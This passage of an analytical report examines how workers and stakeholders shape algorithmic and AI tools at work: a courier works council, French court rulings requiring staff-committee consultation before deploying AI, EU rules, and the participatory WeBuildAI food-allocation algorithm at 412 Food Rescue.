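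The works council wanted a say in how often the app records a courier's position. It could negotiate about the setting, but it didn't know what to ask for. Longer intervals would mean less surveillance, but they might also cause the system to assign couriers worse orders, because its location data would be less precise. A works council member said that they had no idea what the effect would be and that nobody told them.

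This limits the knowledge claim. Couriers know what it is like to work with the app, and they complained a great deal about bad navigation and poorly calculated arrival times. Participation should bring such faults to light, since the company would also gain from fixing them. But couriers can't learn from using the app what will happen if someone changes a parameter. To find that out, they would need the company's data, a trial of both settings, or a simulation like the one in the OECD experiment.

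Management also had less reason to cooperate than at LogisticsCorp, where warehouse workers could refuse to wear a sensor. Couriers produce data by doing their job. Krzywdzinski and colleagues similarly distinguish platforms, where work leaves digital traces automatically, from conventional companies, which have to put effort into producing the data.

Insecure jobs made it harder to speak up. Turnover was high, and many couriers were migrants who depended on the work. One courier feared that the company kept a digital profile and would give unattractive orders to anyone who became rebellious, and felt that some colleagues were reluctant to criticise. The researchers found no evidence that the company used data in this way, although the works council suspected that performance figures came up in appraisal talks. The three management interviews about the company's public position were with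 communications and public affairs staff, who may not know what happens in appraisals. Whether or not the fear is justified, it can keep workers from sharing useful knowledge with people who could act on it.

Most of the conflict was about other matters: pay, bikes, work phones, the size of the delivery area and, above all, the distribution of shifts. Couriers had to compete for attractive shifts at a set time each week, unpaid and sometimes while out on deliveries. They also wanted their last delivery to end near home. Several of these issues are choices about what the software should optimise, although the study describes them as traditional. For example, a rule that the last order must end near a courier's home constrains the dispatch algorithm, even if nobody on the works council has seen the code.

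The study suggests that works councils might do better to regulate the effects of such systems on hours, workload and safety. This would suit couriers' knowledge, because they can tell whether a distance rule has been followed without understanding how the app calculates routes. The company already limited the distance of orders and did not require couriers to make more than two deliveries an hour, so such limits are workable.

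The works council had one strong source of leverage. Delivery companies depend on frequent software changes, so the council could delay an update by withholding its consent and press for concessions on unrelated issues, though this did not improve the update itself.

The contrast between the two companies fits a wider pattern. In *Worker participation and representation*, a report for the EU's workplace safety agency, Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024) describe a Swedish mining company and a Danish manufacturer where representatives helped design AI management systems and so helped prevent risks to workers. They find that negotiated solutions are much less likely where unions and worker representatives are weak. The evidence is thin, because the case descriptions rely on documents and a single interview with a researcher.

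### How often firms consult, and whom

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. Nearly 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one measure to govern algorithmic management software. The most common measure was written guidelines, followed by consulting workers or their representatives, which almost two-thirds of firms using the software reported doing.

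These consultations mostly involved managers, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in showing that consultation falls short. The OECD's brief gives only the total. If TUAC reads the survey correctly, many firms consult the managers who will use the software but not the workers it will direct. The survey respondents were managers themselves, and some may have counted their own involvement as consultation.

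Managers are also poor substitutes for technical experts. Of the managers who used the tools, 27% said they could not easily follow the logic of the software's decisions, and the same share said workers' health was inadequately protected. The delivery couriers' works council was similarly confused. Consulting more managers would not solve this, because someone on either side needs enough access to test what the system does.

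The survey shows that countries differ far more in what firms use the software for than in whether they use it. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that 67% of American firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in the four European countries. For monitoring the content or tone of conversations, the figures were 55% and 6%. According to Stan, the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. Regulation may explain most of the gap with Europe, but only 1% of Japanese firms used software for sanctions, and Japan has no works councils with German-style rights, so management customs probably matter too.

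A firm can also consult the right people too late. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed British call centres in telecoms and finance. They found that 81.3% of respondents had their voices recorded constantly, typically with software that rates the emotional tone of the call. Union representatives said that these scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, and gave them little say over its use in pay or discipline.

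Workers' accounts are less favourable than managers'. In a Finnish survey published by FEPS, a centre-left think tank in Brussels, only a minority of workers were happy with how their employer communicated, and only a minority thought they had any influence over decisions about algorithms. Finland was not in the OECD survey, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The British study also found that workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct the AI's mistakes and workers could challenge their scores. This may only be because better employers are more likely to allow both. But a right to challenge scores lets agents provide information the software may not have, such as why a customer was already angry when the call began.

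## French courts and AI tools introduced without consultation

French employers may have to switch off an AI tool if they ask for staff representatives' views only after deciding to adopt it, as British call-centre employers often do. Between February 2025 and May 2026, French courts issued at least six rulings on whether an employer had to consult staff representatives about an AI tool, and five of those rulings suspended the tool.

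### An opinion the employer can ignore

In French companies with at least 50 employees, article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code requires management to inform an elected staff committee, the comité social et économique (CSE), and obtain its opinion before introducing new technology or making any other major change to working conditions or health and safety. Management can't implement the project while the consultation is under way, according to *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a summary by the law firm Flichy Grangé.

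The committee has a right to precise written information and enough time to study it. If management withholds any of this information, the committee can ask a judge to order its release. Management must later explain what it has done about the committee's opinion and why. But it doesn't have to follow that opinion, and the committee cannot withhold agreement as a German works council can.

The committee has the most power when management skips the consultation. A judge in urgent proceedings can then order management to hold one, suspend the tool in the meantime and set a penalty for each day of delay. A single judge usually makes these orders quickly, and a higher court may later disagree.

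### From a pilot in Nanterre to the Paris Court of Appeal

The first of these disputes began in January 2024, when a company told its committee about plans for several AI applications. Management believed it only had to inform the committee and refused to consult it. The committee sued in June, and management agreed to a consultation in September. In November the committee went back to court, saying the company had put the applications into use without waiting for its opinion. The company replied that it was still testing them.

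On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, held that the pilot was really a first deployment and suspended the applications until the consultation was over. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, a commentary by the business law firm CMS, concludes that employers can't rely on a pilot phase to avoid consultation.

The second case involved Infopro Digital, which publishes trade magazines such as L'Usine nouvelle and Le Moniteur. Its management had run working groups on generative AI for more than a year without involving the staff representatives. Management told the representatives that generative AI was not a new technology and would not affect jobs or the organisation of work, according to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by the representatives that the journalists' union SNJ published.

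On 15 July 2025 the court in Créteil disagreed on both points. The tools could improve the style of articles, transcribe recordings, summarise texts and draft articles from transcripts, so they were likely to affect journalists' work. The court suspended them, on penalty of €1,000 a day, but let the working groups continue. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes this as the first time a French judge expressly treated an AI tool as "new technology" under the article.

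The central committee at France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, objected to two tools. One was MedIAGen, a platform that gives staff secure access to commercial AI tools and lets them build assistants for everyday tasks. About 800 people had been using it since spring 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone. The company argued that staff were already visiting AI websites from their work computers, that MedIAGen only made this safer, and that nobody had to use it.

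The judge rejected this in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). Until 2018 the law required consultation only on major technology projects that were likely to affect jobs, pay, training or working conditions. The current wording has no such threshold, so in her view consultation is required whenever a new technology is likely to have some effect on workers. She accepted that nobody yet knew precisely how MedIAGen would affect jobs, but the company had promised more efficient operations and the automation of daily tasks in its own presentations. She suspended the deployment and ordered a consultation, with penalties of €1,500 a day for up to six months.

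The other tool was Raiponse, a chatbot that had answered employees' personnel questions since 2022. The committee had given its opinion on the first version. In March 2025 the company introduced a second version, based on a large language model, for 1,500 employees. The judge found that the new version mainly added topics and documents, and she required no new consultation. The committee had discussed the risk of employees giving up rights because the chatbot misinterpreted a rule. She replied that the old version had also made mistakes, with only about 85% of its answers correct.

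This part of the order is less convincing. A large language model can give fluent but wrong answers, which employees may find harder to spot than an old chatbot's mistakes. The ruling also lets an employer consult staff on a simple tool, then replace its underlying technology a few years later without consulting them again. German employers have the opposite complaint, that even an update can require months of talks.

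In January 2026 the Nanterre court considered another software replacement. CS Group, a software company with 2,241 employees, used the program Whoz in two of its business units to record employees' skills and generate CVs. When the licence ran out, management chose two successors, Napta and Cornerstone Skills, and informed the central committee without consulting it. Management argued that Whoz had already used AI and that the new programs did much the same.

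In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge largely agreed with CS Group about the functions but still ordered a consultation. The new programs would cover all employees. Management had told the committee that their adoption was "inevitable" and that it would use the data in annual appraisals, project assignments and training plans. It had not used Whoz in appraisals. CS Group had already paused the rollout while awaiting the ruling, and the judge made the pause compulsory.

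Twelve days later, on 10 February, the Paris court ruled for an employer that had offered staff Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a voluntary four-month trial. The employer's committee wanted to appoint an expert, arguing that the trial was a major change in working conditions. The court found that a short trial was too early a stage for consultation, because the employer had not yet decided to deploy the tool. It also found the feared effects, such as job losses and more intense work, hypothetical. Copilot was not meant for any specific task or post, and the judge observed that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

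On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal gave the broadest ruling. A specialist media company had regulated the use of ChatGPT through its IT policy and added an editorial assistant to its intranet that could transcribe recordings, rephrase texts and suggest headlines. The court held that "new technology" means new to the company, even if everyone else in the industry already uses it. As Flichy Grangé explain, it made no difference that some employees had already used AI on their own initiative. The court suspended the tools until the consultation was complete.

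### Effects on work count more than new technology

The rulings make more sense if one asks what would change for employees than if one asks how advanced the software is.

| Tool | What would change at work | Consultation required? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in Nanterre (2025) | Employees already used them during the "pilot" | Yes |
| Infopro's writing tools | AI could take over parts of journalists' work | Yes |
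| MedIAGen | All staff could automate tasks | Yes |
| Raiponse, second version | An existing chatbot covered more topics | No |
| CS Group's skills software | All staff had to expect its use in appraisals | Yes |
| Copilot 365 | Volunteers got general help for four months | No |
| Editorial assistant (appeal) | AI was likely to change journalists' tasks | Yes |

Raiponse probably changed more technically than CS Group's software did, yet only CS Group had to consult. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* likewise concludes from the CS Group order that a tool's use and effects matter more than its technical features. An employer therefore has to consult if it puts an AI tool into real use and the tool is likely to affect employees' work in a way the committee hasn't already considered.

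It is less clear how likely the effect must be. The judge in the MedIAGen case accepted an effect that nobody could yet describe, while the judge in the Copilot case wanted something more definite. They may have differed because the two committees relied on different parts of the same article, one covering any "new technology" and the other only a "major change". CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* argues that the Copilot committee would have lost either way, because consultation makes sense only where a technology has foreseeable consequences for workers. After the Court of Appeal's ruling, a committee would still do better to argue that a tool is new.

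In the MedIAGen and CS Group cases, the judges also relied heavily on what management had written in presentations or said in meetings. This could benefit employers who describe a tool vaguely, as a general assistant with no particular purpose, although a vague purpose gives employees more reason to ask questions.

### What changed after the consultations

Infopro is the best-documented example of what happened after a court ordered a consultation, although most of the accounts come from staff representatives and unions. According to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), a statement by the representatives, management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and Digi, and not until late August. The consultation began in late September. The committees at two Infopro subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, hired the same firm of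 experts, which spent two months on its reports with much help from employees. The experts judged management's plan largely incomplete, and the staff poorly informed and untrained.

Both committees gave unfavourable opinions. Management refused to adopt an AI charter or hold regular consultations as the rollout continued. It promised a training plan and turned the two tools back on. The consultation kept them off for about three months and may have led to some training, but there is no sign that it changed what the tools did or how journalists had to use them.

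The representatives had two expert reports and several meetings, but were angrier afterwards. Research on procedural justice would predict instead that the hearing at least made the decision more acceptable. The representatives may not speak for all employees, but their reaction suggests that a hearing does little for acceptance when participants can see that management had already decided.

On 4 May 2026 management announced that it would abolish all 19 permanent sub-editors' posts and create five for editors who would work with AI across 26 titles, as the representatives report in SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026). Management had long denied that generative AI was a new technology, but it now justified the redundancies by "technological change".

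A union delegate later saw a demonstration of the tool. *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (Bouvines, 2026) describes the demonstration from the union's point of view. The tool fact-checked an article by highlighting the facts in it, and its rewrite made the article longer. Management had opened the redundancy plan before it finished testing the tool. Of the 19 sub-editors, 12 had an offer of another post and seven had none.

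The autumn consultation had covered the principle of using generative AI, and an opinion on that principle did not protect the sub-editors when management later used AI to replace them. The courts intervened again on 15 September 2026, when a judge suspended a plan to cut eight jobs at Gisi in connection with AI (Boursorama, *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*, 2026; Paquette, *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA*, 2026).

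Management's response to a committee opinion is documented at France Télévisions for a different tool, a "production assistant" for the control rooms of its regional network France 3. The network's committee gave its opinion and recommendations in January 2026, and management replied as the law requires. CSE du Réseau France 3's *Résolution des élus CSE réseau France 3* (2026) records that all 24 voting members found the replies to be mostly statements of principle, without a timetable, firm promises about staffing or a plan for mental strain. No video staff had taken part in the workshop that assessed risks at Poitiers, a pilot site. The resolution doesn't describe the assistant as AI, but automating control rooms raises much the same issues.

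No published account of these disputes describes an employer changing or dropping an AI tool because of the committee's opinion. The consultations passed the configuration test only on rollout, which the courts delayed, and perhaps on training.

The court record probably makes consultation look worse than it is. Disputes reach court when relations are already bad, and there is no ruling when a company changes a tool after a friendly meeting. Some managers may also drop a doubtful feature before they have to explain it to the committee. Only a before-and-after comparison of projects at ordinary companies would show these effects.

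### How a pilot settles things early

Even a willing manager will find it harder to change a tool after a long pilot, because the company may already have signed a contract and trained staff. Suppose a care home could choose between two rostering programs at no extra cost before a trial, but would have to spend €30,000 to switch after one. A nurse points out a flaw that costs the home €10,000 in sick leave. Before the trial, this would be a good reason to choose the other program, but afterwards the home would lose money by switching. The nurse has the same legal right to give an opinion in both cases, but after the trial her opinion is much less likely to change the decision.

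This hurts consultation more than co-determination, because a works council with a veto can still make the home pay the €30,000, while a committee that can only advise has to persuade it to.

Yet forbidding all trials before consultation would be a mistake, since a committee that has only a vendor's brochure can't say much that is useful. French courts try to address both problems. Management has to consult before it takes any decision firm enough to affect how the company runs. This applies even if the details are still open, as long as later talks about them could no longer reverse the principle. If a complex project is decided in stages, management has to consult before each decision.

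It is hard to tell when a trial has become a decision. The Copilot trial used volunteers and was set to end after four months, whereas MedIAGen had been in use for more than a year and had 800 users when the judge suspended it. CMS accept that a committee could demand consultation if a trial dragged on and risked leaving it with a decision already made. They also note that some recent collective agreements require management to inform the committee before a test, which makes the committee less inclined to demand a full consultation during the test.

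Such information is useful to employees only if it comes with conditions. Besides an end date and limits on data, a committee could ask management to name the results that would lead it to reject the tool. Otherwise the trial can only end in adoption. According to minutes from SUD FTV (2026), a union at France Télévisions, tests of AI in production there often start with enthusiastic technicians. When members of a technical commission asked about these tests in early May, they learned that management was keeping the fuller report for the central committee's consultation at the end of the month. By then the technicians would already have formed habits and settled on preferred tools.

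### What EU law adds

French judges interpret the Labour Code in the light of the EU's 2002 directive on information and consultation. Newer EU laws deal with AI directly but add fairly little for most employees.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell worker representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024), this category includes many systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring, and those that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. The rostering program in the care home might therefore fall outside it if it considers only contracts and leave requests. The article doesn't require employers to consult workers, but the Act leaves stronger national rights in place.

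The date from which employers must comply is now uncertain. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, and a guide by the French union Solidaires gives the same month as the deadline for high-risk systems at work. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for systems used at work. JSS's *La réglementation va-t-elle bloquer le recrutement par IA ?* (2026), an article in a French legal newspaper, reported in late August that the Act had become only partly applicable on 2 August. French committees lose little from the delay because they already have a stronger right.

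The Platform Work Directive goes further but covers only people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. It entitles them to information about automated systems and human review of significant decisions, and lets them contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It also provides for information and consultation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) was still urging governments to act.

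A Quality Jobs Act could extend similar protection to ordinary employees. The European Commission first consulted 12 trade unions and 22 employer organisations in the winter of 2025–26. The second round ended on 28 September 2026, and its topics included more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring, according to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). At the end of November, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the final text.

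### Consultation or bargaining

Employers have a reasonable argument that suspensions can backfire. France Télévisions built MedIAGen partly because staff were using outside AI services, where company data is less secure. If a judge suspends MedIAGen, staff may go back to those services. The same risk arises whenever a committee delays an official tool and employees can use a free one on their phones.

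Lawyers who advise employers think judges order consultations too readily. The law firm CMS writes that some of the orders stretch legal concepts and rest on debatable reasoning. If every program with an AI feature required a committee's opinion, committees would spend their time on harmless software, and companies would wait months for comments that change nothing. The Infopro case supports the complaint about waiting for comments that change nothing, but this was in large part because management refused to change anything.

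Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover the system's introduction and design. They also want employers to assess risks before and during use, remain responsible for software they buy from others, and suspend systems that prove harmful.

French representatives have asked for terms that would fit well in a signed agreement. At Infopro they wanted a charter, and at France 3 they wanted guaranteed staffing and a say in which indicators management would track. They can only recommend these terms in an opinion, whereas an agreement would bind the employer.

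A right to bargain isn't enough if the employer can refuse to agree. Infopro's management refused for years to negotiate a charter, even though all the unions asked for one. Sweden's 1977 duty to negotiate had the same weakness. Bargaining gives workers more than consultation does only if they can put pressure on an employer that refuses, for instance by striking, or if a third party can decide when talks fail, as a German conciliation board does.

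A court suspension can also discourage an employer from refusing, but only while the consultation lasts. The penalties are also modest, since CS Group would have owed at most €45,000 for failing to open a consultation and at most another €45,000 for failing to suspend the software. A committee could offer to finish the consultation quickly in return for a charter, but an employer that can manage without the tool for three months has little reason to accept.

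Consultation is also one way for unions to get the information they need to bargain. On 30 September 2026 the managers' union CFE-CGC filed a formal alert at RATP, the Paris transport operator, over the lack of official consultation on AI. According to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026), such an alert obliges management to meet the union promptly. Staff elections were due in October, which also gave the union a reason to take a visible stand.

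Management had met the union in June and invited all the unions to a day about AI in September. But the union's leader, Fabien Renaud, said in *IA à la RATP* (Redon, 2026) that they still didn't have a complete picture of where RATP used AI. He knew it was used in offices, transport operations and maintenance, and thought it might also affect recruitment and rosters. Until RATP provides that picture, the union can demand a general agreement on AI but can't identify which systems most need one.

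## An allocation algorithm built with stakeholders at 412 Food Rescue

At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, staff, volunteers and partner organisations set an algorithm's objective themselves, whereas French staff committees can only advise employers on AI tools. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers spent a year with these groups building the algorithm, which recommends an organisation to receive each food donation.

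Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food close to its expiry date. A dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the trip on an app, where a volunteer signs up to drive it. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose a recipient that was convenient or recently used, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

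The charity wanted software to lighten this workload and distribute food more fairly. But fairer distribution could make the service less efficient. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but may leave out the organisations that need it most. Longer trips make it harder to find a driver. The staff didn't know how to balance fairness and efficiency, which made them open to asking other people.

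### Participants and factors

All three employees who oversaw the matching took part, along with eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The participants had answered an email from the charity, and the researchers paid them $10 an hour. All but one were white.

The people who eat the food had no part in the project. The charity didn't have their contact details, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the food reached them to judge the trade-offs. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. These employees know their clients, but they also have their own concerns, such as when a delivery arrives and who has to unload it.

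The researchers then needed a list of factors for the algorithm to consider. They started from those that people had mentioned to Lee, Kim and Lizarondo in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, an earlier study of the charity whose third author worked there. They kept the most common factors for which they had reliable data, eight in all:

- the travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
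- the income level, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood
- the time since its last donation, and its total donations over three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

They deliberately left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might hint at the clients' race, age or sex and bias people's answers.

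### A model of each person's preferences

In an hour-long session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two imaginary recipients, and the participant chose which should get the donation. A computer then looked for the weights that best explained that person's choices. The result is a linear score, in which each factor counts for a fixed amount:

score = β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2 + … + β₈ × factor 8

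Each person has their own weights β. For example, suppose a volunteer cares only about poverty and travel time, both measured from 0 to 1, and her score for a recipient is 3 × poverty − 2 × travel time. She would score three possible recipients as follows.

| Recipient | Poverty | Travel time | Volunteer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Youth club | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Shelter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

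People don't always choose the option with the higher score, especially when two options are close. The researchers therefore used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which adds a random error to each score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that someone prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((score of x − score of y) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The volunteer's scores for the shelter and the pantry differ by 1, so she would choose the shelter about 76% of the time. The pantry and the youth club differ by only 0.3, and she would choose the pantry about 58% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

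The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other more complicated models, but with so few answers per person, the linear score predicted best, and it was the easiest to explain. Its drawback is that it can only rise or only fall as a factor increases, so it can't represent the views of several participants who preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones.

In another session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. The 15 people who completed all the individual sessions then answered 50 new questions and compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the model the computer had learned from their answers, and five chose their own rules.

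For the 14 people with complete data in *WeBuildAI*, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers on average, and the rules they wrote themselves predicted 78%. Guessing would get 50%. The learned models ranged from 94% for a food pantry employee to 56% for one volunteer, whose own rules predicted 80%. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rules even though they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought that a policy should follow from principles and distrusted his case-by-case answers.

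### Combining the rankings

For each donation, every person's model ranks the eligible recipients, and this ranking counts as that person's vote. The Borda rule combines the votes into one list. With m recipients, a recipient in position k on someone's ranking gets m − k points from that person, and the final list is ranked by total points, highest first. The researchers chose this rule because it is simple and works well despite errors in the estimated preferences.

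In the example with three recipients, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose a dispatcher looks only at travel time, the manager of a meals service looks only at poverty, and the volunteer uses the score above.

| Recipient | Dispatcher | Meals manager | Volunteer | Total with equal votes | Total with 46, 24 and 19 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 111 |
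| Youth club | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 70 |
| Shelter | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** | 86 |

With equal votes, the shelter wins. The last column uses the same points but multiplies the dispatcher's by 46, the manager's by 24 and the volunteer's by 19, so the pantry wins.

These are the weights the project used for staff, recipient organisations and volunteers, with the remaining 11 votes going to donors. The researchers averaged the weights that participants proposed. All but one participant thought that influence should depend on a person's role. Thirteen of 15 gave the charity's staff the most weight, because the staff run the service and know all of it. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last. Donors have no further role once the food has left their building.

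Each group divided its votes equally among its members. Three employees therefore had about 15 votes each, while eight people from recipient organisations had three each. Participants had chosen to give the organisation nearly half the votes on its own algorithm. This could reflect respect for the staff's knowledge, but people who answer a charity's email and give it several hours are also likely to trust it already.

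A known weakness of the Borda rule is that the winner can depend on which other candidates are available. Suppose the dispatcher has 40 votes instead of 46. If only the pantry and the shelter are available, the shelter wins by 43 to 40. If the youth club is also available, the pantry wins by 99 to 86, although nobody ranks the youth club first. This matters at a food charity because the candidates change with every donation, as some organisations are closed and others can't take meat.

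The program shows a dispatcher the top 12 recipients, their Borda scores and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Nearly all participants liked this, since a dispatcher might know, for instance, that one organisation loves peaches because it makes pies.

### Results on past donations

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity received between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

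| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to a single recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm distributed food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, and the typical trip became slightly shorter. The feared trade-off between fairness and driving time did not appear. A person with 100 donations to place can't compare 380 organisations each time, so the dispatchers' choices had probably been far enough from the best solution for the algorithm to improve both.

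This is good evidence for using an algorithm but weak evidence for building it with stakeholders. Choosing recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32, more equal than the algorithm's 42, so food can be distributed more evenly without using anyone's preferences. The preferences probably explain why more food went to poor areas, since random choice doesn't favour those areas. But every participant wanted to favour them, and a designer working alone might well have done the same.

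A better comparison would have been to run the same donations through the three employees' models alone. The difference between that run and the original would show what the other 20 participants had changed. The employees gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than other factors, while the other groups tended to weight most factors about equally. The researchers had everything they needed for such a run, but the paper doesn't report one.

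The simulation also applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face. It checked opening hours and whether a recipient could take the type of food, but it did not account for recipients turning down donations or for trips with no driver.

### Trust and the staff's own decisions

All the participants said that the charity's openness and concern for fairness made them trust it and the algorithm more. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could be useful came to trust it "wholeheartedly". A donor trusted it because he had got to know the researchers.

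This happened before the algorithm had directed any real donations, which supports the consent claim. The evidence is limited because the people who asked about trust had also built the system, and no group of stakeholders saw the algorithm without having helped to design it.

Openness also reduced one volunteer's trust in the charity. She saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair, because everyone had contributed to it.

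The staff learned things about their own work that they could use without any algorithm. They had all been following the charity's mission, but their models showed that they understood it differently. Some favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and they disagreed about how much poverty should count. They had also assumed that volunteers mainly wanted short trips, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave a recipient's needs as much weight as the length of the drive. One employee concluded that she had probably been hearing only from the volunteers who complained.

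This supports the knowledge claim better than the Gini index does. The charity had been making decisions for volunteers based on a wrong idea of what they wanted, and participation corrected that idea. A survey might have done so with fewer resources, but staff would have had no reason to ask a question they thought they could already answer.

### No sign of live use

The team built the recommendation tool into the charity's customer-management software, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. *WeBuildAI* describes deployment as the next step. As far as published reports show, dispatchers never used the algorithm for real donations, so nobody knows whether it would have produced the same gains with actual recipients and drivers, or whether trust would have lasted after a few bad recommendations.

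The charity has since adopted other systems. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort volunteers' feedback. The tool officially launched in May 2025 and had analysed more than 600 comments by the time of the paper. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes an algorithm that deals with uncertainty about whether volunteers will pick up the food.

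The nearest successor is Suggested Nonprofits, a tool presented in *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* by Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that grew out of the charity. The tool recommends recipients to dispatchers and is meant to help organisations that receive food less often. Its purpose is similar to that of the 2019 algorithm, but there is no indication that it uses the participants' models or their weights.

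### People change their answers

The method assumes that people have preferences stable enough for a model to learn. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed, but in controversial cases about 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from the one they usually gave.

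This limits how accurate a model can be. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will match their new answers only 86% of the time. Some of the errors in the food charity's models may therefore come from people's inconsistency.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney study with 404 people and fitted a model to each person's answers. Prediction error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot than for the most stable group, and predictions for them tended to get worse over time. Other participants relied on fewer factors from one session to the next. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, and their choices alone can't show which. A designer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue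 but respect a considered change of mind.

Both studies asked members of the public to make hypothetical kidney decisions, and they may be less consistent than a dispatcher judging familiar organisations. Random errors also partly cancel out when 23 models vote, though not if the method biases everyone's answers in the same direction.

One employee at 412 Food Rescue thought about daily operations and favoured short trips when she compared pairs of recipients, but favoured poor areas when she wrote rules. She chose the model based on the pairs because she found it more realistic. The nurses, however, gave more weight to need when they judged roster conflicts. Concrete cases therefore don't reliably produce kinder or more practical answers, and whoever designs the questions has some influence over the result.

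Preferences can also change because of the process itself. A researcher interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) had built a similar allocation system, and found that participants often began by wanting resources close to themselves and later started to care about poverty. The researcher compared modelling such views to "trying to hit a moving target". This looks like the reflection that participation is supposed to encourage, but a model trained early then represents a view the person no longer holds. Eight people at 412 Food Rescue left before they could compare their models, and all 23 models still counted in the final algorithm. The researchers considered letting people update their models at any time, which would help as long as people kept doing it.

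### Choices outside the vote

Participants could weight only the eight factors on the list, which included poverty. In the earlier interviews, people had also considered it important how quickly an organisation can hand out food to its clients, which matters a great deal when food is about to expire. Speed was not on the list, presumably because there was no reliable data on it, so participants had no way to give less priority to organisations that might not distribute food before it spoiled.

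The list may also have created an incentive to vote selfishly. The researchers argue that selfish voting is almost impossible, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. But a pantry that serves 500 people knows it is large and would benefit from a high weight on size in nearly every decision. One such pantry could not achieve much with three votes out of 100, but many large pantries voting this way could influence the result together.

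A vote also can't settle how the votes are counted. At the food charity, participants proposed the weights, but the researchers decided to average the proposals and count each person equally. A newer system, described in *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025), also models each group's preferences, but it tries several ways of reaching a compromise and picks the one that performs best on a set of measures. Someone still has to choose those measures and decide how much each one counts. The system can also run on preferences that researchers have made up, in which case nobody has participated.

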